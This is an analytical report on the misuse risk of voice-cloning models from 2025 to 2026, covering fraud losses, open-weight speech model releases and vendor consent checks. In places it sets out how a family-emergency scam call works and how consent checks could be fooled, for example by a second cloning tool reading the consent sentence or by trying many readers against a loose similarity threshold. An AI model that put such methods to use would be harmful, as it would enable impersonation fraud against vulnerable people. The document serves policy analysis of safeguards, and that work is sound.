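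Two cases from 2025 show how hard it is to tell whether a text model contributed to a fraud. In March, an older person in Missouri who was buying a property received wiring instructions that appeared to come from the title company, and sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The next month, a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account after a similar deception. The FBI describes both as email fraud and mentions neither a text model nor a cloned voice. A text model could have written the messages in seconds, but a competent fraudster could have written them without one in a few minutes. Either loss would be large compared with the year's total for distress calls.

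Phishing figures are no easier to interpret. Complaints about phishing and similar deceptions fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while reported losses rose from $19 million to $216 million, or from about $63 per complaint to more than $1,100. If text models had mainly made phishing more common, complaints might have risen. Fewer complaints with larger losses might mean that the models mainly made phishing more persuasive, but might also reflect a change in who reports or in what criminals ask for. The category includes phone calls as well as emails and texts, so even a clear trend would not isolate the effect of text models.

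The FBI describes how fraudsters use text models to produce thousands of conversations, each different enough to look personal, and emails that sound like a company's chief executive. This is close to what OpenAI feared when it withheld GPT-2. By 2025 there were 4,356 complaints about investment fraud that mentioned AI, but the complaints do not show which models the criminals used or whether a developer could have stopped them.

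Kapoor and colleagues found the same weakness in research on spear phishing, the use of deceptive messages tailored to one person. They examined a 2023 analysis in which Hazell described how unskilled criminals could have a language model write the messages. Hazell did not show that these emails would get past the filters in email services and operating systems. Those filters can block a dangerous message whether a person or a model wrote it, because they can also examine the sender, links and attachments.

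An email service can inspect a message before anyone reads it, but a phone call usually reaches the victim unscreened. Barrington and colleagues note that software for detecting fake audio mostly works on finished recordings rather than live calls, and that monitoring every phone line would create its own privacy problems. Some extra caution about releasing speech models is therefore reasonable, even if text-based fraud causes larger total losses.

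### The family-emergency call, step by step

Kapoor and colleagues assessed one analysis of the risk from voice cloning, published by Ovadya and Whittlestone in 2019. They found that Ovadya and Whittlestone identified the threat and stated their assumptions clearly, but said little about how well existing defences worked and hardly compared the risk from open models with that from closed models or other tools. Kapoor and colleagues did not conclude from this missing evidence that voice cloning adds little risk, and the analysis they assessed predates ElevenLabs.

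They also worked through all six steps for two other dangers. They judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, where defenders can use the same tools, and considerable risk in fake sexual images of real people. Voice cloning resembles the fake images in that someone without expertise can target a particular person using software on a home computer, but the victim of a fake call can often expose it by making another call. The same six steps can be applied to a call from a supposed relative in trouble.

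A fraudster could clone a young man's voice, call his grandmother, pretend to be him, say he has been arrested, and ask for money immediately. The fraudster may have no technical skill but must find a recording of the grandson's voice, the grandmother's number, and evidence that the two are related. A live call also requires software that can generate replies to her questions in his voice quickly enough.

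This fraud does not depend on voice cloning, since an impostor can cry, blame a bad line, or hand the phone to a supposed lawyer. The FBI includes such calls in its category of confidence and romance fraud, where losses rose from $672 million in 2024 to $929 million in 2025. Because the category also covers romance scams, the increase does not show whether losses from fake emergency calls rose. To judge how much cloning adds to the existing risk, an assessor would need a count of these calls from before cloning became common, which the published totals do not provide.

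A grandmother who gets a call that seems to come from her grandson can defend herself by hanging up and calling his usual number. If she goes to a British bank to withdraw the money, staff trained to recognize fraud may call the police. UK Finance credits this scheme with preventing £58.8 million in losses in 2025. If she instead transfers the money to another British account, her bank must usually reimburse her up to £85,000, according to City AM. In the United States, the FBI tried to freeze transfers in 642 cases involving people over 60 and saved about half of the $65 million at stake. A freeze works only if the victim reports the fraud quickly, and it cannot recover cash that she has handed to a courier.

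The evidence that voice clones add risk is the weakest part of the case for caution. In the listening experiments, a clone passed for a particular stranger about 80% of the time. The experiments did not measure how many more people would send money after hearing a clone, because no participant was asked for money or heard an impostor without a clone for comparison.

The harm from scam calls depends on how many are made as well as how convincing each one is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang makes 10,000 calls without cloned voices and persuades 1% of the people it reaches, which gives 100 victims. Cloning doubles its success rate to 2%, but finding recordings and family connections takes so long that it can make only 5,000 calls, so it still has 100 victims. If software also did the research, the gang could make all 10,000 calls and would have 200 victims. Most of the added harm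 in this example depends on automating the research, a task for which a text model might be more useful than a speech model.

Releasing another model similar in quality to the tools already available in 2024 would probably have added few fraud victims. A model that was much cheaper, or far better at live conversation, could have added more.

In principle, people can easily defend against the added risk by calling back on a known number or agreeing a family password in advance. Both methods work equally well against a poor clone and a perfect one, but the fraud is designed to frighten people out of checking. Phone networks and banks may be able to help without listening to calls. UK Finance describes a service called Scams Signal, in which mobile networks send banks information in real time. A bank could in principle use such information to question a large payment made during a suspicious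 call. Consent checks and watermarks might also reduce misuse of services that adopt them, but a criminal can choose a service that does not.

The $5 million could be too low, since some victims never report the crime or never realize that the voice was synthetic. Others may blame a clone because the voice seemed familiar, when it was an ordinary impostor who sounded upset, so the figure could also be too high. The experiments used clear recordings of strangers, while the fraud relies on a loved one's voice, a telephone line and panic, so their results may not apply to real calls. Cloning probably makes an individual call more convincing, but the available figures cannot show whether it has made this fraud much more common.

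### How the developers' reasons hold up

OpenAI's claim that a voice no longer proves identity has the best support. Voice clones from a cheap public service fooled most listeners, who had little success spotting them even when they knew to expect fakes. The experiments didn't test the software that banks use to recognize customers by voice, but journalists had already fooled such software with clones.

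The same evidence weakens the case for withholding another model, because the clones that fooled these listeners came from a product already on sale. To justify a longer delay, a developer would need to show that its model was better or cheaper in a way that mattered to criminals, or that banks and families were using the time to change their habits. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI published no such evidence with the systems they withheld.

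The FBI's loss figures cannot establish whether cloned voices or generated text does more harm, because the FBI does not separate the two kinds of AI and victims can seldom recognize generated text. If anything, the figures suggest that text does more harm, since the largest losses came from investment fraud and business email fraud, which both rely heavily on written messages. The argument that removing cloning sacrifices little does not depend on which does more harm.

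Better data would not be very hard to collect. A complaint form could ask whether the caller sounded like someone the victim knew, and investigators could follow up a sample of those cases to look for recordings and for the service that produced the voice. If most clones came from hosted services, stricter checks by those companies could prevent a large share of the fraud. If most came from downloaded models, such checks would do little, and banks and phone networks would have to provide most of the protection.

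## Open-weight speech models, complete and partial, 2025 and 2026

Microsoft had kept VALL-E and VALL-E 2 private, but on 25 August 2025 it let anyone download VibeVoice, a voice-cloning model designed for podcasts and other long conversations. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), a project page with a dated log of changes, the model could produce up to 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. Users could supply a recording of each person they wanted it to imitate. Eleven days after the release, Microsoft announced that people had misused VibeVoice and took down the code.

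Among other developers of open-weight speech models, Kyutai and Mistral AI left out the part that enables voice cloning, at least at first, while Alibaba, Resemble AI and Zyphra released everything. All five had models that could copy a voice from a short recording, so they differed in what they chose to publish.

### Microsoft publishes VibeVoice and takes it back

Microsoft built VibeVoice in two sizes, both based on text models from Qwen, a family of open-weight models by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. In the model card (the description published with a model) for the larger version, Microsoft ruled out several uses, including cloning a real person's voice without explicit, recorded consent, passing off generated audio as a genuine recording, and changing a speaker's voice live during a phone or video call. It also ruled out much less alarming uses, such as making background music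 or generating speech in languages other than English and Chinese.

According to the model card, Microsoft put a spoken disclaimer in every audio file saying that AI had generated it, added an inaudible watermark, and logged requests in scrambled form to look for patterns of abuse. People who ran the model at home could use software without any of these precautions.

On 5 September, Microsoft wrote that it had discovered "instances where the tool was used in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", which was to help researchers in speech synthesis work together. Microsoft did not describe what people had done, how many cases it had found or how it had found them. It also did not say whether anyone had suffered harm or whether the cases involved cloned voices. Using the model to impersonate a company director for fraud would have broken the rules, but so would using it to generate Spanish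 speech. Impersonation is the most likely explanation, because Microsoft is unlikely to have withdrawn the model over its use in Spanish, but this is a guess.

The notice was also too vague for other developers to learn much from the case. If the misuse consisted of crude celebrity clips, like those that followed the launch of ElevenLabs, it added little to what people already knew. If someone had used VibeVoice to steal money, the case would have been some of the first direct evidence that a large company's open voice model had caused harm. Microsoft could have published the number and type of incidents without naming victims or explaining how to repeat the abuse.

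In an early version of its notice, preserved in another programmer's copy of the project, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it had disabled the project until it was confident that out-of-scope use was "no longer possible". Microsoft could not have met that condition, because it could not reach the copies on other people's computers. In the later version, Microsoft says only that it has removed the code, and sets no condition for its return.

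Other people had posted a public backup of VibeVoice by 4 September, the day before the notice. Microsoft had released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the software. The larger model is missing from Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face, but another account there offers a copy, with instructions for cloning a voice and for generating a podcast between two cloned speakers.

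Microsoft disabled the online demonstration of the smaller model, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, but left the weights on its own account, and the model's page was still up in August 2026. The collection lists the page as last changed on 22 January 2026, so Microsoft does not seem to have simply forgotten about it. Microsoft's withdrawal made VibeVoice less convenient for newcomers but did not stop people from getting or running it.

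On 3 December 2025, Microsoft published a smaller model, VibeVoice-Realtime, which starts speaking about 0.3 seconds after it receives text. This speed suits a voice assistant, but a fraudster would also need it to hold a live conversation in someone else's voice. Microsoft supplied the voices only as embeddings, without an encoder to make new ones. On 16 December it added voices in nine more languages and 11 English voices in different styles.

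The real-time model was popular even though it had only preset voices. Hugging Face listed 649,000 downloads for it and 35,100 for the older model, which could clone voices. This is not a fair comparison, because Microsoft had removed the code that went with the older model.

### Kyutai's case against watermarks

Kyutai released its speech model in July 2025 without the function that clones a voice from a ten-second sample. It said it was not releasing this function directly "to prevent abuse". The public version accepts only voice embeddings that Kyutai has already computed. Kyutai offered several hundred voices, mostly from collections of recordings made for speech research. People who wanted more could suggest other collections with suitable licences or donate their own voices.

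Kyutai said it had not used a watermark instead because users can easily turn off watermarking in an open-source model. Its early experiments had also shown that the watermarks in existing speech systems did not survive when it compressed and restored the audio with Mimi, its own public codec. Meta's tests of its Audiobox watermark had not included this kind of compression.

The first reason is the stronger one for a developer of open weights. Turning off a watermark may only require deleting a line of code, while replacing a missing encoder takes skill, recordings and computing time. But withholding the encoder makes it harder to imitate a particular person, whereas a watermark can help a listener or an investigator recognize synthetic speech in any voice. Someone who used one of Kyutai's preset voices to pose as a bank employee would not need the encoder and would leave no watermark. Kyutai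 could have used both safeguards, and even a watermark that is easy to remove might help identify careless users.

Accepting donated voices kept some of the benefits of cloning, but mainly for people who were happy to share their voices with everyone. A patient who was losing the ability to speak, like the one in OpenAI's Voice Engine trial, would have had to let every user of the model speak with her voice. Anyone could also use the preset voices, which came from people who had recorded sentences for research collections whose licences allowed reuse. Some of them may not have expected to become standard voices in a program with about 150,000 downloads a month. Leaving out the encoder protects only people whose voices are not in the model's collection.

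Kyutai changed course six months later, in January 2026, when it published Pocket TTS and let anyone who ran the model on their own computer clone a voice from any recording. It added five languages in April. On its page about speech models, Kyutai presents cloning as a feature of Pocket TTS and does not mention abuse. It still invites visitors to that page to donate voices for the older model.

Kyutai may have concluded that withholding cloning no longer prevented much harm. Alibaba released a complete cloning model, Qwen3-TTS, in the same month, and Resemble AI and Zyphra had already released theirs in 2025. This argument from marginal risk is reasonable, but it does not account for the fact that Pocket TTS runs on an ordinary processor, so people no longer needed a graphics processor to clone voices at home. Kyutai did not publish an estimate of how much that added to the risk.

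### What Mistral AI kept back from Voxtral TTS

Mistral AI released Voxtral TTS on 26 March 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral releases an open-weights ‘speaking’ AI model with Voxtral TTS* (2026) reported that it could run on most consumer hardware, including modern laptops, and that Mistral described it as highly adaptable to new voices. The downloadable version could not clone voices because Mistral had left out the encoder, though readers could easily have concluded otherwise. Mistral's guide to running the model with vLLM, a program for serving AI models, lists 20 preset voices and directs anyone who wants a different one to AI Studio, the company's paid platform.

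Voxtral TTS's strongest ability was voice cloning. *Voxtral TTS* reports a blind test in which native speakers compared the model's clones with those of ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5, judging naturalness, expressiveness and similarity to the original speaker. They preferred Voxtral in 68.4% of cases. Mistral also used software to score how closely the clones matched the original voices.

| Language | Voxtral similarity | ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 similarity | Listeners preferring Voxtral |
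|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.762 | 0.541 | 87.8% |
| German | 0.721 | 0.489 | 72.0% |
| English | 0.786 | 0.489 | 60.8% |
| French | 0.587 | 0.378 | 54.4% |
| Dutch | 0.720 | 0.598 | 49.4% |

Voxtral had a clear lead in the software's scores for every language, but Dutch listeners were evenly divided. The listeners judged both naturalness and similarity, while the software measured only similarity. The listening test also used only two well-known speakers in each language. Even so, a model that could run on a laptop at least matched one of the leading paid services at copying voices.

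Mistral wrote that it was releasing the Voxtral TTS weights to support further research, but researchers who download them cannot repeat the cloning test to check its results, because the release does not include the encoder. Critics made a similar complaint about GPT-2 in 2019, but OpenAI did give several universities access to the larger versions.

Mistral did not cite safety as its reason for leaving out the encoder, either in the paper or in its guide. Safety could still explain the choice, since the encoder is the part a cautious developer would withhold. In the guide, Mistral's advice on responsible use only reminds users to obey the law and avoid misuse. Kyutai, by contrast, had stated its reason in the announcement.

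The commercial explanation has more support. In comparisons using preset voices, listeners preferred Voxtral to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS only 37% of the time. Mistral gave away preset-voice synthesis, where it trailed Google, and charged for the function in which it led. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* put the price at $0.016 per 1,000 characters.

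Mistral also did not allow commercial use of Voxtral TTS. Slator noted that it had released earlier Voxtral models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does. Mistral attributed the change to the preset voices, which came from research recordings with non-commercial licences. Those licences do restrict commercial use, but Mistral chose the recordings and could have hired actors instead. They also do not explain why the encoder was missing.

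Mistral was more restrictive still with the successor, Voxtral Mini TTS 3, which it launched on 20 October 2026. *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers* (Bartlett, 2026) reported that nobody could download the weights and that Mistral charged $13 per million characters. Mistral's *Voxtral 3* announced that customers could also run the new models on their own servers. They had to arrange this with the sales team, according to an article of the same name (2026) on Le Recul, a French site that checks claims about AI. Mistral offered basic voice cloning and a more accurate service called Pro Voice, which needed 30 minutes of recordings.

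Le Recul also pointed out that none of the four Voxtral 3 models was available to download, a first for a Voxtral family. Only one of the four generates speech. The other three transcribe it and cannot imitate anyone, so preventing impersonation does not explain why Mistral withheld them. A wish to sell access explains all four decisions, although safety may also have been a reason to withhold the speech model.

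A commercial restriction can still make people safer, because Mistral has some idea of who is using the model when customers have to open an account or sign a contract. But a company that withholds cloning in order to sell it will supply anyone who pays, unless it also checks whose voice the customer is copying. It may also give the encoder away if a competitor's free model makes cloning hard to sell. A company worried mainly about abuse would care less about that competitor's prices, though the free model would still make its caution less useful.

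### Developers that released everything

Alibaba published Qwen3-TTS in January 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its Base model clones a voice from a few seconds of speech, a second version provides nine built-in speakers, and a third creates a voice from a written description. Bartlett reported that the smaller Base model generates speech in ten languages and takes up 2.5 gigabytes. Someone outside Alibaba had compressed it to about 1.9 gigabytes for use with or without a graphics processor.

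Ronacher (2026), in *Custom Voices With Qwen3-TTS*, shows how an ordinary programmer could use the model to voice the narrator of a family video game project. Ronacher had first used Kokoro, another open speech model, but switched to Qwen3-TTS because it could clone voices, which would make the narrator sound less like everyone else's. This is a small example of how, when one developer leaves cloning out, users who want it for harmless reasons go to another that includes it.

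For the article, Ronacher used 28 seconds of a recorded conference talk. The recording was not ideal, but it was enough for a "halfway convincing" imitation, and Ronacher remarked that it would not be very hard to trick a grandmother with one over a poor phone line. This is one user's impression, which Ronacher didn't test on anyone, but it fits the listening experiments with ElevenLabs clones. Unlike in those experiments, the software was free and ran on the user's own computer.

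Ronacher also blended the cloned voice with an invented one. The mixture soon stopped sounding like Ronacher but kept some features of the original. Blending lets people create a distinctive voice that belongs to no one, which is useful for games and films. It also makes consent harder to define, because there is no obvious point at which a blend stops being a copy. A list of forbidden voices, as OpenAI proposed in 2024, would have the same trouble with blends as it would have had with Sky.

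Alibaba had documented no way to make a cloned voice sound sad or whisper on instruction, but Ronacher did it by combining two of the published models. Alibaba had released both openly, so this did not require breaking a safeguard. It shows that a developer who tests each model separately may miss what people can do by combining them. In a fraud that depends on a relative sounding frightened, control over emotion might matter as much as how closely the clone matches the relative's voice.

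Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic voices, released its Chatterbox model in 2025 with voice cloning and software that adds an inaudible watermark to help identify the audio as synthetic. Kyutai, by contrast, tried to prevent voice cloning and did not watermark its audio. Kyutai's first objection to watermarks applies to Chatterbox, since users can run the model without adding one. The watermark is therefore most useful for recognizing audio from people who have no reason to hide that it is synthetic.

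The American company Zyphra has published several generations of voice-cloning models. When it released the first, Zonos-v0.1, it argued that releasing models of this quality would significantly advance speech synthesis research. It later advertised "extraordinary voice cloning fidelity" for the second, ZONOS2. In November 2026 it added a smaller model. *ZONOS3-Mini* reports that this model has 0.9 billion parameters, compared with 1.6 billion for each version of Zonos-v0.1, and covers 43 languages. The model creates the voice embedding on the user's own computer from a clip of five to ten seconds.

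| Model | Sample needed | Licence | Can people clone voices with the public files? | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyutai TTS, July 2025 | 10 seconds | CC BY 4.0 | Not directly | Missing encoder |
| VibeVoice, August 2025 | A recording of each speaker | MIT | Yes | Spoken disclaimer and watermark |
| Chatterbox, 2025 | A short recording | MIT | Yes | Watermark |
| Qwen3-TTS, January 2026 | A few seconds | Apache 2.0 | Yes | None that checks whose voice it is |
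| Voxtral TTS, March 2026 | 3 seconds | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Not directly | Missing encoder |
| ZONOS3-Mini, November 2026 | 5 to 10 seconds | Apache 2.0 | Yes | None that checks whose voice it is |

All of these licences except the one for Voxtral TTS allow commercial use. A licence does little to prevent fraud, because someone who plans to steal money is unlikely to worry about breaking its terms. It is better at protecting income. For example, Fish Audio published the weights of Drama 3, a large speech model, in October 2026. Bartlett reported that companies could use it commercially for free only if their revenue was below $500,000 a year, and needed a separate licence to run it as a hosted voice service. Mistral could have used similar terms to protect its sales while still publishing the encoder, but it would have had to find and pursue the companies that ignored them.

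### The same developers' text models

Microsoft and Mistral were more willing to publish models that produce text than models that produce speech, even within the same model family. In January 2026, four months after removing the code for VibeVoice's speech model, Microsoft added a transcription model, VibeVoice-ASR, to the same project. It transcribes up to an hour of speech and labels who said what. Microsoft published its weights and instructions for training it further. Mistral had allowed commercial use of earlier Voxtral models, which take in speech and produce text, before it restricted the one that produces speech.

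These pairs are a better comparison than Voxtral TTS and a general chatbot, because the models in each pair came from the same company, used similar technology and appeared within about a year of each other. The main difference was that only the speech synthesis models could imitate a person. Transcription models can also do harm, for instance by making it easier to search thousands of intercepted calls, but neither company seems to have treated that as a reason to hold its model back.

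Microsoft has also published several generations of its Phi text models on Hugging Face, and Mistral has released the weights of many of its text models, including the Ministral 3 family on which it built Voxtral TTS. But Bartlett reported in October 2026 that Microsoft offered its new decision-making model, Decision-1, only through online services, although it had built the model on open Qwen weights. Mistral's preference for open text models also looks less firm than it did in March, now that it has closed the transcription models in Voxtral 3.

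Alibaba made its speech model Qwen3-TTS as free to use as many of its text models. Other companies built on its models, including Microsoft, which used Qwen text models for both VibeVoice and Decision-1. Alibaba may have had more to gain from having other developers depend on Qwen than from selling voices, but this is speculation. The release of Qwen3-TTS shows that greater caution about voices was neither technically necessary nor an industry-wide rule.

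### How much a missing encoder can prevent

By the time Mistral published Voxtral TTS, a fraudster who could not clone a voice with it could download Qwen3-TTS instead. Withholding the encoder therefore prevented harm only to the extent that Voxtral made better clones than the complete models, or worked better in some languages. Mistral compared its clones with ElevenLabs's but not with Qwen's, so its published results do not show how large that advantage was. Kyutai was in a slightly better position in July 2025, when there were fewer free alternatives, but people could already download Zonos-v0.1 and Chatterbox.

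Withholding the encoder works better against casual abuse than against organized abuse. Someone who wants to make a classmate say something embarrassing may give up when a program offers only preset voices, while an organized gang will look for another program or pay someone skilled to help. If the most convenient speech software didn't include cloning, fewer people would clone a voice on a whim, even with other tools available. Nobody seems to have measured how many people would give up, though this would be more useful to a developer than another comparison of voice quality.

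The missing encoder appears to be a modest drawback for honest users. Hugging Face counted about 87,000 downloads of Voxtral TTS in a month, all of them without cloning. Ronacher's switch from Kokoro suggests that some of these users would have preferred to add their own voices, though the download count doesn't show how many. But both honest users and fraudsters could get cloning elsewhere, so the missing encoder probably made little difference to either group by late 2026.

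Partial release has one advantage that doesn't depend on competitors. A developer can add voice cloning later, as Kyutai did with Pocket TTS, but cannot take it back once it is released, as Microsoft discovered. A developer who is unsure about the risk loses little by publishing the preset voices first, as long as it uses the time to study how people misuse them and publishes what it finds.

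## Voice cloning sold with consent checks, 2025 and 2026

A company can ask whose voice each user is copying only if it keeps the cloning model on its own servers instead of publishing it. OpenAI began asking this of more customers on 22 December 2025. In *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) announced broader access to Custom Voices, the name OpenAI had chosen for the cloning service it postponed in March 2024.

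OpenAI still limited the service to "eligible customers", who had to apply through an account director or the sales team. Salama gave safe use as the reason but did not explain what made a customer eligible. It is easier to find out who a customer is and why they want a voice through a salesperson than through a sign-up form. But salespeople want to win large customers, so their approval is weaker evidence of caution than a review by people with no stake in the sale.

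The intended uses had also become more commercial. OpenAI's partners in 2024 included doctors restoring a patient's voice, while Salama wrote about customer support agents and brand avatars. Consent is easiest to obtain for commercial uses like these, because a company can hire an actor who signs a contract and records a consent statement on the same day.

By December 2025, Custom Voices worked with one of OpenAI's models for live conversation. In September 2026, OpenAI brought them to a newer model, GPT-Live-1. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* says GPT-Live-1 can listen and speak at the same time and works over the telephone.

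### Voices made from a description

By October 2026, any OpenAI API customer could create a voice by describing it in words, but only approved customers could create one from a recording.

A description might ask for a calm adult with an American accent, a mid-range pitch and a steady pace. OpenAI saves the resulting voice so the customer can reuse it. Creating a voice is free, and each organization can have up to 100. Customers may not ask for a child's voice or an imitation of a named person or fictional character.

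This split makes sense if the main danger is impersonation. A description such as "a calm American with a mid-range pitch" fits millions of people, whereas a recording captures one person's voice. Meta's 2023 tests of Audiobox support the distinction, since speech generated from a description alone resembled the target speaker much less than speech generated with a sample.

Described voices also reduce what OpenAI gives up by restricting cloning. In 2024, Age of Learning used Voice Engine to get a wider range of speakers than the preset voices offered. A company like that could now invent up to 100 speakers without copying anyone, but only for live conversations, because described voices do not work with OpenAI's ordinary text-to-speech service.

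The separation between described and cloned voices is not perfect. OpenAI advises customers to change one quality at a time and compare the results, and a patient user could do this to get closer to a famous voice. A description is probably too imprecise to reproduce a particular private person's voice, but the dispute over Sky showed that a voice can upset someone without being a copy. OpenAI warns that voices generated from descriptions may not be unique.

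A described voice, like a preset one, is good enough for a fraudster posing as a bank employee, and GPT-Live-1 can hold the conversation. OpenAI forbids impersonation and tells customers to disclose that the speech is AI-generated, but a criminal would ignore both rules. OpenAI has therefore restricted copying a particular person's voice, but it lets every customer generate convincing live speech in an invented one.

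### How OpenAI checks a speaker's consent

If OpenAI has approved a furniture company for voice cloning and the company wants an actor's voice for its telephone service, the actor makes two recordings.

In the consent recording, the speaker reads a sentence that OpenAI has written. It begins "I am the owner of this voice" and gives OpenAI permission to create a synthetic voice model from it. OpenAI provides the sentence in 16 languages. Any departure from the script causes the check to fail.

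The other recording is the reference sample, which can last up to 60 seconds. For GPT-Live-1, it must contain at least five seconds of speech, not counting silence. OpenAI recommends a quiet room and a professional microphone, since the model copies the actor's pauses and habits as well as her tone.

The company uploads the consent recording and receives an identification number, which it submits with the voice sample. OpenAI rejects the request if the two recordings come from different speakers. If they match, the company can use the new voice immediately, and it can reuse the same consent if the actor wants to submit a better sample. Each organization can create up to 20 voices from recordings and 100 from descriptions.

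OpenAI does not explain how it compares the speakers. The usual method is to turn each recording into a voice embedding and accept the pair if the embeddings are similar enough. Raising the similarity threshold makes the check less likely to accept two people who sound alike, but more likely to reject an actor who had a cold during one recording.

Repeated attempts make a loose threshold worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly accepts 1% of pairs of different speakers. A fraudster with a recording of the victim could ask 50 other people to read the consent sentence. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one reader would pass would be about 40%. Choosing readers who sounded like the victim would raise it further. A company can prevent this by limiting failed attempts or investigating customers who have many of them. OpenAI also approves each customer,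 which makes such an attack harder to begin.

OpenAI also keeps some records that might help an investigator. Some customers use an option called Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not store their data. The option is available for the speech that GPT-Live-1 generates, but not for creating the voice. After a complaint, OpenAI might therefore be able to find out who created a voice but not what the customer made it say.

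### What a spoken sentence cannot establish

If the software works as intended, the check shows that the speaker in the sample also read the consent sentence. This prevents the easiest kind of abuse, which is uploading a podcast or voicemail greeting and immediately cloning the speaker. With such a check, the magician who cloned President Biden's voice for the New Hampshire call could not have done it just by uploading a speech.

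The consent check compares two recordings, but it doesn't establish who the speaker is. An impersonator, like the singer Ford hired to replace Bette Midler, could record both the consent sentence and the voice sample, and the two would match. The impersonator's claim to own the voice would also be true. In 2024, OpenAI proposed a list of forbidden voices to deal with imitations of prominent people, but its guide to creating custom voices doesn't mention one.

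The sentence also gives permission to OpenAI but leaves out most of what an actor would want to agree to, including the furniture company's name, the purpose and an end date. The actor needs a separate contract to prevent the company from using her voice in a political advertisement. OpenAI rejects a consent number that belongs to another project, but the wording does not tie the recording to one customer, so a dishonest employee could in principle take the file to another approved customer and upload it again.

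The most serious weakness is still that a fraudster can have another cloning tool read the consent sentence in the victim's voice, then submit the result with a genuine sample. The first clone may be good enough to pass OpenAI's speaker match but too slow or unnatural for a telephone conversation, so fooling the check would get the fraudster a better one.

In 2024, OpenAI was testing a consent check that used randomly generated text. Unlike a fixed sentence, random text prevents a fraudster from reusing an old recording, but it would not stop a cloning tool that can read new text within seconds. To catch synthetic consent, a company would need to test whether the recording came from a living person, and the listening experiments suggest that it could not rely on employees to judge this by ear.

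The consent check can also exclude people with good reasons to want a clone. The young patient whose voice doctors restored with Voice Engine might not have been able to read the sentence exactly, and a recording of her current voice might not have matched her old one. OpenAI could make exceptions for hospitals, but a staff member would have to judge the evidence of consent that the software normally checks.

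### Google and xAI

Google added voice cloning to its Gemini speech models on 23 September 2026, when it released Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and the cheaper Flash-Lite TTS. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*, reported that Flash TTS can recreate a voice from a 30-second sample. The customer must also supply a recording of the voice's owner giving consent, and Google checks that the same person is speaking in both recordings before it creates the voice.

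According to Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, both new models can clone voices, while Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS and Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS can neither clone voices nor create them from descriptions. Google thus added both functions to Gemini in the same generation of models, when open cloning models had been available for more than a year. Google describes no separate approval for customers who want to clone voices, so it relies more on the consent recording than OpenAI does.

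Google allows 200 custom voices per project, counting both cloned voices and voices generated from descriptions. It deletes voices that go unused for a year. Developers can also store a cloned voice themselves as a key that expires after seven days, and these keys don't count toward the limit. The limit therefore seems meant more to manage storage than to prevent abuse. OpenAI, by contrast, sets a lower limit for cloned voices than for described ones, in line with their greater risk.

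Elon Musk's company xAI offers voice cloning only in the United States, excluding Illinois, according to its guide *Custom Voices*, last updated on 15 October 2026. Customers can create up to 30 voices for free in xAI's web console, from clips of up to two minutes. Only customers with an enterprise contract can create them automatically through the programming interface.

The interface requires only an audio file from those enterprise customers. They can add a name, an accent or a tone, but there is no field for a consent recording, and the guide doesn't mention any comparison between speakers. xAI may ask for more in the console or in its contracts. If it does not, someone with an account could upload another person's interview and use the clone immediately.

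xAI does not say why it excludes Illinois, but the reason is probably legal. Illinois has an unusually strict law on biometric data, which covers voiceprints and lets people sue companies that collect them without written consent. A cloning service could arguably fall under it. If so, the exclusion would be a clear case of legal risk shaping access to a voice model. But it protects the company better than it protects people in Illinois, because a customer in Texas could still clone the voice of someone in Chicago, or use a clone to call them.

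| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may clone from a recording | Customers approved through the sales team | Developers using Gemini's programming interface or AI Studio | Customers in the United States, except Illinois |
| Proof of consent | Fixed sentence, matched to the sample | Spoken consent, matched to the sample | None described |
| Longest or stated sample | 60 seconds at most | 30 seconds | 120 seconds at most |
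| Limit on cloned voices | 20 per organization | 200 stored per project, including described voices | 30 per team |
| Marking of cloned speech | No specific mark described | Watermark and content credentials | None described |

The limits on the number of voices do little to stop a fraudster imitating one person, but they could hinder automated fraud. Using 10,000 different voices at once would require 500 approved organizations at OpenAI or 334 teams at xAI. The limits also make it hard to build a public cloning service on either company's model. In 2024, OpenAI had explicitly forbidden its partners to build one. But xAI's limit applies only to the voices a team holds at one time, so customers can delete one voice to make room for another.

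Microsoft had required customers to get its approval and provide recorded consent since 2021, long before OpenAI did. Companies could therefore have sold voice cloning this way, without waiting for a technical breakthrough, throughout the period in which Microsoft and Meta kept their research models private.

### Consumer Reports and a change at Speechify

Smaller companies had been selling cloned voices for years, often with fewer checks. In 2025 the American consumer organization Consumer Reports assessed popular products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify, and reported in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of the six companies had not taken basic steps to stop people from cloning voices without permission.

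Consumer Reports urged companies to confirm by technical means that the speaker had agreed to be cloned. It also argued that products with minimal safeguards might already break consumer protection laws, in which case regulators could act without waiting for a law on voice cloning. The assessment examined the companies' precautions but didn't measure the harm their products caused, so it can't show how many frauds a better check would have prevented.

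These precautions were still far from standard two years after people abused ElevenLabs' first public version. The checks were also less useful when people could turn to tools without them. Resemble AI, for example, sold a hosted service but also gave away Chatterbox, which anyone could run at home without asking the company to approve a voice.

Speechify substantially changed its consent check in September 2026. Until then, developers cloning a voice through its programming interface gave the speaker's name and email address as evidence of consent. Anyone could type these in, so they showed only that the developer claimed to have permission.

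Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes its replacement consent check. The developer enters the speaker's full name and receives a phrase that works only once and soon expires. The speaker reads it aloud, and Speechify transcribes the recording, compares it with the phrase, and rejects it if the speaker is not the person in the voice sample. Unlike OpenAI's fixed sentence, the single-use phrase prevents someone from reusing an old consent recording.

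Speechify's listed reasons for rejection include a misread phrase, a different speaker and too little speech. They don't include synthetic speech, so a good clone might pass. The developer supplies the speaker's full name and the new process doesn't require an identity document, so the name doesn't prove who the speaker is.

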